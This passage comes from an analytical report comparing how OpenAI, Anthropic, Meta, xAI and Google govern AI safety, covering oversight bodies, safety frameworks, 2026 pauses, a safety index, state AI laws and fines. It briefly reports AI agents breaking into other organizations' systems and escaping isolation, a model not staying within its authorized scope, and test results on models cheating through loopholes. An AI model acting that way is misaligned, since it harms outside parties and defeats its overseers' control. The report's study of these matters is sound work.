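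Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company since 2023 to pause if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals kept going.

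Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. TIME reported that Amodei and the board had approved this change unanimously. The trust's directors must therefore have voted for it, including Liddell, who had joined less than two weeks before. The trustees' advice does not appear to be public, and none of them seems to have objected openly.

The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan. His argument is serious, because a developer that falls far behind loses most of its influence over how others behave. The trust had three of the six directors, too few to win a contested vote, but its number of seats did not decide the matter because its directors did not contest the vote.

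The change made the trust's job harder. While the pledge stood, a trustee who doubted a new model's safeguards could ask whether the company had kept its promise. Now she has to argue that the danger is great enough, and Anthropic's lead large enough, to justify stopping, and the managers know far more about both.

Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests, which the company disclosed on 30 July. Not For Private Gain considered the OpenAI incident more serious, but critics' questions about what OpenAI's committee knew and did apply equally to the trust. Anthropic has never had to answer under oath. The trust has faced no lawsuit like Musk's, and it has no agreement with an attorney general that critics can check line by line. Its public record is therefore thinner, which should not count in its favor.

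### What made the powers usable

The five episodes differ less in what the oversight bodies were legally allowed to do than in the circumstances in which they acted.

| Episode | Information | Support inside the company | Cost of acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Directors had evidence but did not share it | Nearly all staff opposed them | Possible collapse | Reversed in days |
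| OpenAI's two formal delays | Managers supplied test results | No pushback, according to Kolter | Unknown, apparently bearable | Delays granted |
| Tests before the Hugging Face attack | No sign that the committee knew | Staff chose to continue | Slower testing | No known intervention |
| Limits on Mythos | Managers shared the concern | Managers agreed | Lost sales | Limited release |
| End of Anthropic's pause pledge | Board voted and consulted the trust | Directors unanimous | Risk of falling behind | Pledge dropped |

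The oversight bodies got what they wanted when managers told them about a problem and had little objection to the remedy. Neither body is known to have imposed a costly decision on managers who opposed it. Managers at both companies may usually be cautious enough that this is unnecessary, but the Hugging Face incident makes that hard to believe of OpenAI.

The committee's access to information is the easiest condition to improve. If staff had been required to report every loss of control to the committee within a day, a report would have reached Kolter by the end of May. Such a rule would produce many reports, so the committee would need a few people of its own to read them. Neither change requires a new law or a different share structure.

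Employee loyalty is harder to secure because a charter cannot guarantee it. OpenAI's 2023 directors had spent little time with the employees whose support they turned out to need, and did not tell them why they had fired Sam Altman. Staff would be more likely to trust a committee on a large decision it could not explain if it had spent several years explaining its smaller ones.

Employees' financial interests put more pressure on both bodies as the companies grow. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were worried about one share sale. Anthropic's employees can now see their share price change every day, and OpenAI's expect a listing in 2027. If Anthropic's trust wanted to hold back the company's best model for six months, it would be asking thousands of people to accept a lower share price and to trust evidence it might be unable to show them.

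## Whether safety conduct differs between the two kinds of company

As far as outsiders know, neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has forced a costly decision on unwilling managers. The two companies may still be more careful than Meta and xAI, because managers who expect hard questions may prepare better and a public mission may attract cautious people.

### What the four companies have done

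Most entries below on safety reports and outside testing come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies. In a safety report, often called a system card, a developer publishes its tests of a new model.

| | Meta | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | February 2025; second version by June 2026 | Draft February 2025; full version August 2025 | December 2023; revised April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | September 2023; third version February 2026 |
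| Safety report for the model in the index | Yes (Muse Spark) | Yes (Grok 4.1) | Yes (GPT-5.5) | Yes (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Outside testers named for that model | Eight firms | None | Five organizations | One, the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Unauthorized actions by models, 2026 | A model hacked another company; public by August | None reported | Agents attacked Hugging Face; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Models broke into other organizations' systems; Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July |
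| Pauses and delays, 2026 | Muse agent, April to September | None known | Training paused in August and September; GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Mythos restricted in April; riskier training paused in August |

OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks more than a year before Meta and xAI did. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline for a pledge that 16 companies had made at a government summit in Seoul.

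That lead has since shrunk. Meta has revised its framework, while OpenAI left *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) unchanged for 16 months. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite only after the Hugging Face attack.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the first, because it mostly covers models after release and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

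Both kinds of company have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

Outside testing does not differ consistently by type of control either. Meta named eight firms for Muse Spark, though four mainly advised on biological risks and another, Scale AI, was 49% owned by Meta. Anthropic named only one tester, a government body with no stake in the company. OpenAI named five, including the British institute and its American counterpart. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.5 widely before those tests ended, whereas Meta's outside tests ended before broad internal use.

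Models at three of the four companies broke into other organizations' systems. Nobody has reported a similar incident at xAI, which could mean that none happened or that nobody looked.

### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI has the longest list of pauses, partly because it had the worst accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had paused some training and testing, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

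OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with extra safeguards.

OpenAI paused training again later that month. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back to meet its safety standards.

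This was probably one of the costliest acts of restraint by any of the four companies. It is weaker evidence for the mission-bound structure, because an ordinary company might also refuse to sell a model that exceeds its instructions, particularly two months after such models attacked another firm. OpenAI's post says that the Safety and Security Committee "may" oversee such decisions, so its role in this one is unclear.

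Another report from the same summer suggests the opposite. The Financial Times said that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains in place.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Meta delayed its Muse agent for five months, which was longer than any known pause at the mission-bound companies, though the delay affected a consumer product rather than the training of a more capable model.

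Some of the restraint came from the US government, so it is not evidence about either company's structure. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that Anthropic had already received a similar directive about two of its models.

### How outside experts graded them

For its index, the Future of Life Institute's staff collected, up to 3 June 2026, public documents and questionnaire answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew best against a fixed standard and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

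| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |

The two mission-bound companies rank highest, but this is partly circular because legal structure is one of the governance indicators. The order stays the same when I convert the letter grades back into numbers and leave out the governance area, with Anthropic at 2.46, OpenAI at 2.12, Google DeepMind at 2.00, Meta at 1.00 and xAI at 0.54.

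Companies that publish a lot score higher on the index, and xAI scored lower because it did not return the questionnaire. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's score does not reflect it. Hostility to Musk probably does not explain xAI's F, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

xAI also ranks near the bottom on other measures, but the rest of the companies do not divide by who controls them. In 2025, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. xAI scored 14 out of 100, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM, which has neither a controlling founder nor a mission body, scored 95.

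In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan published tests of how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's two best performers 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

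Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best on a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. OpenAI's first place on cheating should also be treated with some caution, because Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

### Grok's failures

xAI has the worst public record of the four, and its failures followed its own design choices. In early July 2025 it told Grok, which answers users' posts on X, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames.

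xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologized four days later. It blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X's users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

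A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. The business consequences were small. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts, and on 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. xAI did not publish a safety report for Grok 4 until six weeks after the launch.

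Around the New Year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to reporting collected in the index. Researchers estimated that it produced about 3 million in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that depicted children.

On 4 January 2026 xAI warned that it would act against users who made illegal content. On 15 January it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people, but reporters found that Grok's separate app would still make such images, which people could post on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month. In March three teenagers filed a class action.

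Many of the victims were people whose photographs somebody else had uploaded. They were not xAI's customers, so they could not punish the company by leaving. A board that cared only about revenue would have had weak reasons to act early, whoever held the votes.

Founder control probably still contributed. Musk had complained publicly that Grok was too politically correct, the company changed Grok's instructions to suit him, and nobody there could overrule him. But the index's reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a hired chief executive could have chosen not to staff one.

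### Warnings that managers did not follow

Employees at both kinds of company have reportedly warned their managers without success. Court filings that became public in January 2026 alleged that Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual conversations, despite repeated warnings from Meta staff. Meta called the account inaccurate and said New Mexico, which was suing the company, had chosen its documents selectively.

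OpenAI staff reportedly recommended telling Canadian police about a user who seemed likely to hurt people. Managers allegedly refused and only banned the account, and the user opened another. Eight months after the ban, the suspect carried out an attack. Altman apologized, and OpenAI loosened its rules for referring users to the police.

If the allegation about Meta is true, it shows a danger specific to founder control, because employees had nobody above Zuckerberg to turn to. OpenAI's staff could in principle have gone to a committee with real authority, though nothing public suggests that the case reached that committee.

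### Google as a test case

Google helps to separate founder voting control from founder management, which go together at Meta. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes, but a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. Google has no mission body.

Google, whose founders hold the votes, scores only 0.27 points below OpenAI, which has a mission body, and 0.69 above Meta, whose founder also holds the votes. This suggests that founder control alone does not make a company careless and that a mission body is not necessary for care. The widest gap between consecutive scores among the five companies is between two whose founders hold the votes.

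Google's safety record also has weaknesses. The company updated its safety framework with a third version in September 2025 and an addition in April 2026, according to Google DeepMind (2025). But the index's reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model.

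DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014, may explain Google's score better than the fact that a hired chief executive has to persuade a board and cannot simply follow his own view of the risk. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. But Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

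DeepMind's leaders had also wanted a mission-bound structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, and that Google had refused. Google employs these people without having that structure, and its grade is nearly as high as OpenAI's. This is the best evidence in this comparison that people matter more than structure, although it comes from a single company.

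Google's founders can still influence its work. Brin returned to help with Gemini, and in a February 2025 memo he urged staff to work 60 hours a week and complained that Google kept building "nanny products".

### Careful people choose careful structures

Founders usually choose how their companies are governed, so a mission-bound company may behave well because of the kind of person who would set one up. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all founders are careful, and that 80% of careful founders choose a mission-bound structure, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that careful founders run a safe company 90% of the time and the rest 30%, whatever the structure. Then 78% of mission-bound companies would be safe, compared with 42% of founder-controlled ones.

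Four out of five mission-bound companies would then have careful founders, compared with one in five of the rest. The proportion of safe companies in each group would be:

Mission-bound: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

Founder-controlled: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%

An observer would see a gap of 36 percentage points and might credit the structure for it.

Anthropic fits this example well. Its founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, then designed the trust meant to restrain their own company. Musk fits it less well because he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year.

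The sample is also very small. If the index ranked companies at random, the two mission-bound companies would take the top two of five places one time in ten. Counting all nine companies in the index lowers this to one in 36, which makes luck a poor explanation, but the four added companies are Chinese or European and differ in many ways besides who controls them.

Mission-bound companies also behave differently from each other. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models, because it would not support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign firms. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in 2024 and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in 2025.

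The refusal cost Anthropic money and is good evidence that its leaders will sometimes accept a financial loss for a principle. Amodei announced it months before the founders had their special share, and there is no sign that the trust had to pressure him. The index's reviewers still criticized Anthropic's military work. They cited reports linking its model to a strike on an Iranian school that killed many children, and Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model.

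Changes in rank over time are more informative than a single ranking. The index ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk had decisive control throughout, so founder control cannot explain why Meta rose and xAI fell.

Meta hired new leaders for its AI work in 2025, and the reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to risk afterward. This supports the view that a company's leaders affect its safety conduct. New laws may also have pushed Meta to publish more, and part of xAI's fall may simply be due to the missing questionnaire.

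### What would separate structure from people

The clearest evidence would come from how both kinds of company respond to the same warning. For example, an outside evaluator might find the same serious flaw in comparable models at several developers, each of which would have to decide whether to release its model. If mission-bound companies held back more often, their structure might be the reason, though the people running them might also explain some of the difference.

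Collecting enough cases would take a long time. If mission-bound companies held back 60% of flagged models and founder-controlled companies 30%, researchers would need about 42 flagged models from each kind of company for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would probably need more, because decisions by the same company are related.

A single well-documented case of the Safety and Security Committee overruling OpenAI's managers might be more useful. The managers could record their recommendation on each release before the committee decides, and the company could later publish the recommendation and the decision. If the committee stopped a release the managers had recommended, the managers' own caution could not explain the decision. A record with no such cases would be harder to interpret, because managers may not recommend releases they expect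 the committee to veto.

Researchers could also watch how a company's conduct changes when only its leaders or only its control structure changes. Anthropic's founders gained their voting majority in November 2026, and the same people stayed in charge. If the company's conduct deteriorates over the next few years, the listing or the new votes are more likely to be the cause than a change of personnel. Researchers will be able to study the effect of a change in leadership when Amodei, Altman or Zuckerberg leaves and the structure stays the same.

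Even a good test may not fully separate the effect of a company's structure from the effect of its people, since much of a structure's effect comes through who is chosen. Paul Christiano has a vote on OpenAI's releases because the 2025 agreements required a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Meta and xAI could hire someone equally worried about AI, but Zuckerberg or Musk could ignore that person's advice.

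## Whether corporate form still matters once law binds

Drug companies, like AI companies, differ in who controls them. A foundation holds most of the votes at Novo Nordisk, while Eli Lilly has no controlling owner. Patients rarely need to know this, because neither company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the law required similar approval for AI models, it might matter much less whether a founder or a trust controlled the company that made them.

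The argument that corporate form stops mattering once law binds has three premises:

1. The law covers the decisions that matter for safety.
2. Regulators enforce it strongly enough to change what the largest AI companies do.
3. Companies obey it to the same degree whoever controls them.

### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in 2028.

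All three put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They deal with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition is limited to cases where the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

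The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | The company | The company | The company | The company, usually following a voluntary code |
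| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | The European Commission may evaluate a model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, if the company has registered | None, if the company has registered | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
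| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the laws leave to the company

Each state law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and internal use. It does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

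Suppose one company's framework promises not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards. Another's promises only that managers will consider the testers' views. If testers defeat the safeguards at both companies and both release their models anyway, the first company has broken California law, but the second may not have.

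Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. At most, the law required Anthropic to publish the change and justify it.

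State law has even less effect on models that a company uses only internally. In California, a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office keeps the summaries confidential and has no power to order a change.

The attack on Hugging Face may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke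 that behavior. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone.

None of these laws sets the pace of development. A company can start a training run ten times larger than its last one without asking a regulator. OpenAI chose to pause its training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic chose to pause its riskier training.

The federal government has some influence over releases. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), an executive order signed in June 2026 set a 30-day review period for the most powerful models so that the government could see them before the public did. The right to see a model is much weaker than the right to block its release. Outsiders also cannot check how much the government asks for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan,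 2026) reported that the rules resulting from an August White House meeting between officials and the largest developers were not public.

European Union law comes closest to governing the decision to release a model, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw one. But the Commission would usually act after the model was on sale, and its order would apply only in Europe. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it has much less effect on a model that stays inside an American laboratory.

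### Fines beside revenue

Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, a rate of about $258 billion a year. The most California can fine it for one violation is $1 million, which Meta takes in about every two minutes at that rate. OpenAI and Anthropic fall somewhere between SpaceX's AI segment and Meta in the table.

| Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share | $3 million as a share | Maximum EU fine |
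|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the threshold in the state laws) | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million |
| $3.2 billion (SpaceX's AI segment in 2025) | 0.03% | 0.09% | $96 million |
| $50 billion (illustration) | 0.002% | 0.006% | $1.5 billion |
| $258 billion (Meta's current rate) | 0.0004% | 0.001% | $7.8 billion |

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than obeying the rule. Suppose a company with $50 billion of revenue has promised in its framework to fix a model's safeguards before release. The work would take six months and cost $5 billion in lost sales, or about $27 million a day. A $1 million fine equals the sales lost in 53 minutes of delay. Even the largest EU fine, about $1.5 billion, equals only about 55 days of lost sales. A company that cared only about money would therefore pay the fine and release the model, unless it feared a recall, lawsuits or a loss of customers.

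The state penalty limits apply to each violation, and SB 53 does not say how to count violations. If a court counted every day or every customer separately, the total could become serious. To collect 1% of Meta's yearly revenue, though, California would have to prove about 2,600 violations.

Legislators chose these low limits. The California bill once allowed fines of up to $10 million. New York first set its maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, then cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the higher limits would have been small for the biggest companies, since Meta takes in $30 million in about an hour.

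Only a state's attorney general can enforce these laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that none of them gives private citizens a right to sue. An attorney general with a limited budget may have little reason to spend years on a case worth $1 million.

Older laws are more expensive to break. Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health could cost it $18.6 billion, about 7% of a year's revenue. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack also relies on older laws and seeks court orders as well as money. The law is therefore strong enough to influence these companies after they have hurt people, but much weaker when a company has broken a safety rule and nobody has been hurt yet.

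### Whether a founder responds to fines

A fine costs a chief executive money through his shares, and it may also cost him his job. If he owns a fraction a of the company, the fine is F, it raises his chance of dismissal by q, and the job is worth J to him, then his expected loss is:

Loss = aF + qJ

Suppose a hired chief executive owns 0.1% of a company and values his job at $100 million, while a founder who cannot be dismissed owns 13.4%, as Zuckerberg does.

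| Fine | Rise in the hired executive's chance of dismissal | Hired executive's loss | Founder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 percentage points | $5 million | $134,000 |
| $1.5 billion | 20 percentage points | $21.5 million | $201 million |

Small fines affect hired executives almost entirely through the scandal that comes with them, so they barely affect a founder who cannot lose his job. Large fines cost the founder far more than they cost the hired executive, but a founder worth many billions may mind losing $201 million less than an employee minds losing $21.5 million.

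Two well-known fines fit this pattern. In September 2016, regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million, about 0.2% of its yearly revenue, because staff had opened accounts customers had not asked for. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, left within five weeks. In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, over its handling of users' data. Facebook's share price rose on news of the amount, and Zuckerberg remained chief executive and chairman.

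These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Stumpf had been attacked in Congress, and investors had expected Facebook's fine. A founder with secure votes is also freer to follow an expensive rule, because shareholders who resent the cost cannot dismiss him. Founder control probably makes small penalties less effective, but it doesn't make a founder more likely to break a law he takes seriously.

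The companies' responses to Europe's code of practice in 2025 are weak evidence about the same question. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Google signed all of it, although its founders hold about half the votes. Signing was voluntary, so Meta's refusal broke no law and showed only that it would not accept commitments it considered to go beyond the Act.

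### When a company writes its own rules

When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, it matters more who writes that framework. Strict promises become legally enforceable, while vague ones barely constrain the company. Such a law could therefore widen the difference between a careful company and a careless one.

OpenAI's two frameworks show how much choice a company has. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking it. The narrower framework leaves out two provisions of the older Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level of danger and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are good enough.

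California may still have a way to enforce the older promises. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a promise published with no intention of keeping it could be one. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that simply changed its mind would probably be safe.

This kind of law can also discourage companies from being candid, since their lawyers can reduce legal risk by deleting every specific promise. A founder who wants to move fast has no reason to overrule the lawyers, but a mission body might. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards that neither framework mentions, and Anthropic's board must consult the trust before it changes the company's main safety policy.

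New York's law could reduce this difference. It requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail" and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If the office set minimum standards for testing, companies would have less freedom to write vague frameworks.

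The same office will learn little about who controls the developers. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so OpenAI would have to name its Foundation and Microsoft. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50% or more. If the office measures ownership by share of equity, Meta would not have to name Zuckerberg, and xAI would have to name SpaceX but not Musk.

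### What companies lobby for

Whoever controls a company also influences which laws it has to obey. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version of the bill than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. PPC Land reported that the draft of the June executive order had a 90-day review period, and that Trump delayed signing the order after the industry objected. The signed order allowed 30 days.

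Control of a company's lobbying may matter more than control of any one release decision, such as holding back a dangerous model, because a bill the company helps to weaken affects every developer's releases.

Mission-bound companies have not all lobbied in the same direction. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. Meta set up a political committee in California in 2025 to support candidates who favored lighter regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund a political group opposed to strict state rules. Anthropic's endorsement was a smaller concession than it might seem, because the company already published a safety framework and a report with each major model.

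The mission bodies have little control over lobbying. OpenAI's mission-only rule may not cover a campaign against a bill, and the Safety and Security Committee may never review one. A law requiring companies to disclose their positions on AI bills to such committees would cost little and give the mission bodies a chance to object.

### Regulation through corporate form

In the 2025 restructuring agreements, officials regulated OpenAI through its corporate form. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which does not let him stop a model, but his agreement with OpenAI lets the Safety and Security Committee do so.

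Legislators who write a rule must guess which dangers will matter in several years, or hire experts who can keep up. With a committee, officials need only make sure that its members see the test results, have a duty to the public and can say no. The committee can then act on a danger that nobody in government has heard of.

An official cannot fine a committee for misjudging a risk. The attorneys general's method also depended on OpenAI's history as a charity. They had no similar power over the two founder-controlled companies, Meta and SpaceX.

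Law and corporate form can also strengthen each other. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who manage serious risks report dangers anonymously, and to pass those reports to the company's officers and directors every quarter. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach Zico Kolter, who gets the same information as the directors and whose committee can halt a release. SpaceX's directors also receive such reports, but they cannot dismiss Musk.

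The reporting rules have gaps that a mission body could fill. SB 53 protects covered employees when they take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. One of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. The committee could ask OpenAI to adopt its own rule protecting such contacts.

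### Rules that reach inside any company

Some laws apply to a company's internal decisions regardless of who controls the votes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires the outside accountants. Controlled companies are not exempt. Meta and SpaceX must therefore have directors without ties to management oversee their accounts, even though Zuckerberg and Musk choose those directors.

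The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook went further by requiring Zuckerberg to certify personally, every quarter, that the company's privacy program meets the FTC's terms. A false certification could bring him civil or criminal penalties. This personal liability solves part of the problem with fines, because his votes cannot protect him from prosecution. No state AI law requires a chief executive to sign a similar statement about safety tests.

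From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so Scale AI, which tested Meta's Muse Spark model, could not audit Meta while Meta owned 49% of Scale. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, and it must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

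Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a move from asking companies to document their safety practices to making them show that the practices work. This is an improvement, but the auditor checks compliance with a law that lets the company write its own safety framework, so a company could pass every year by making weak promises and keeping them. The law also lets the company choose its auditor, so managers can avoid firms with a reputation for being difficult. A better rule would have independent directors choose the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

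The bill containing the audit requirement passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

In September 2026 the White House also turned to audits and boards. Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will set up four layers of checks:

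- controls on its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The committee would work quite differently at each company, even if every company kept its commitments. At Anthropic, it could be the existing safety committee, whose two members the trust chose. At Meta and SpaceX, the members would owe their seats to the founder. The quoted text doesn't protect members from removal or let the committee halt a release. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so OpenAI might need another one on the board of the business.

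The accord also creates no common auditor and sets no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies choose their own. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump praised them for "tremendous self-policing". The text does say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress did so, it could add the protections that audit committees already have.

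### What law can take over

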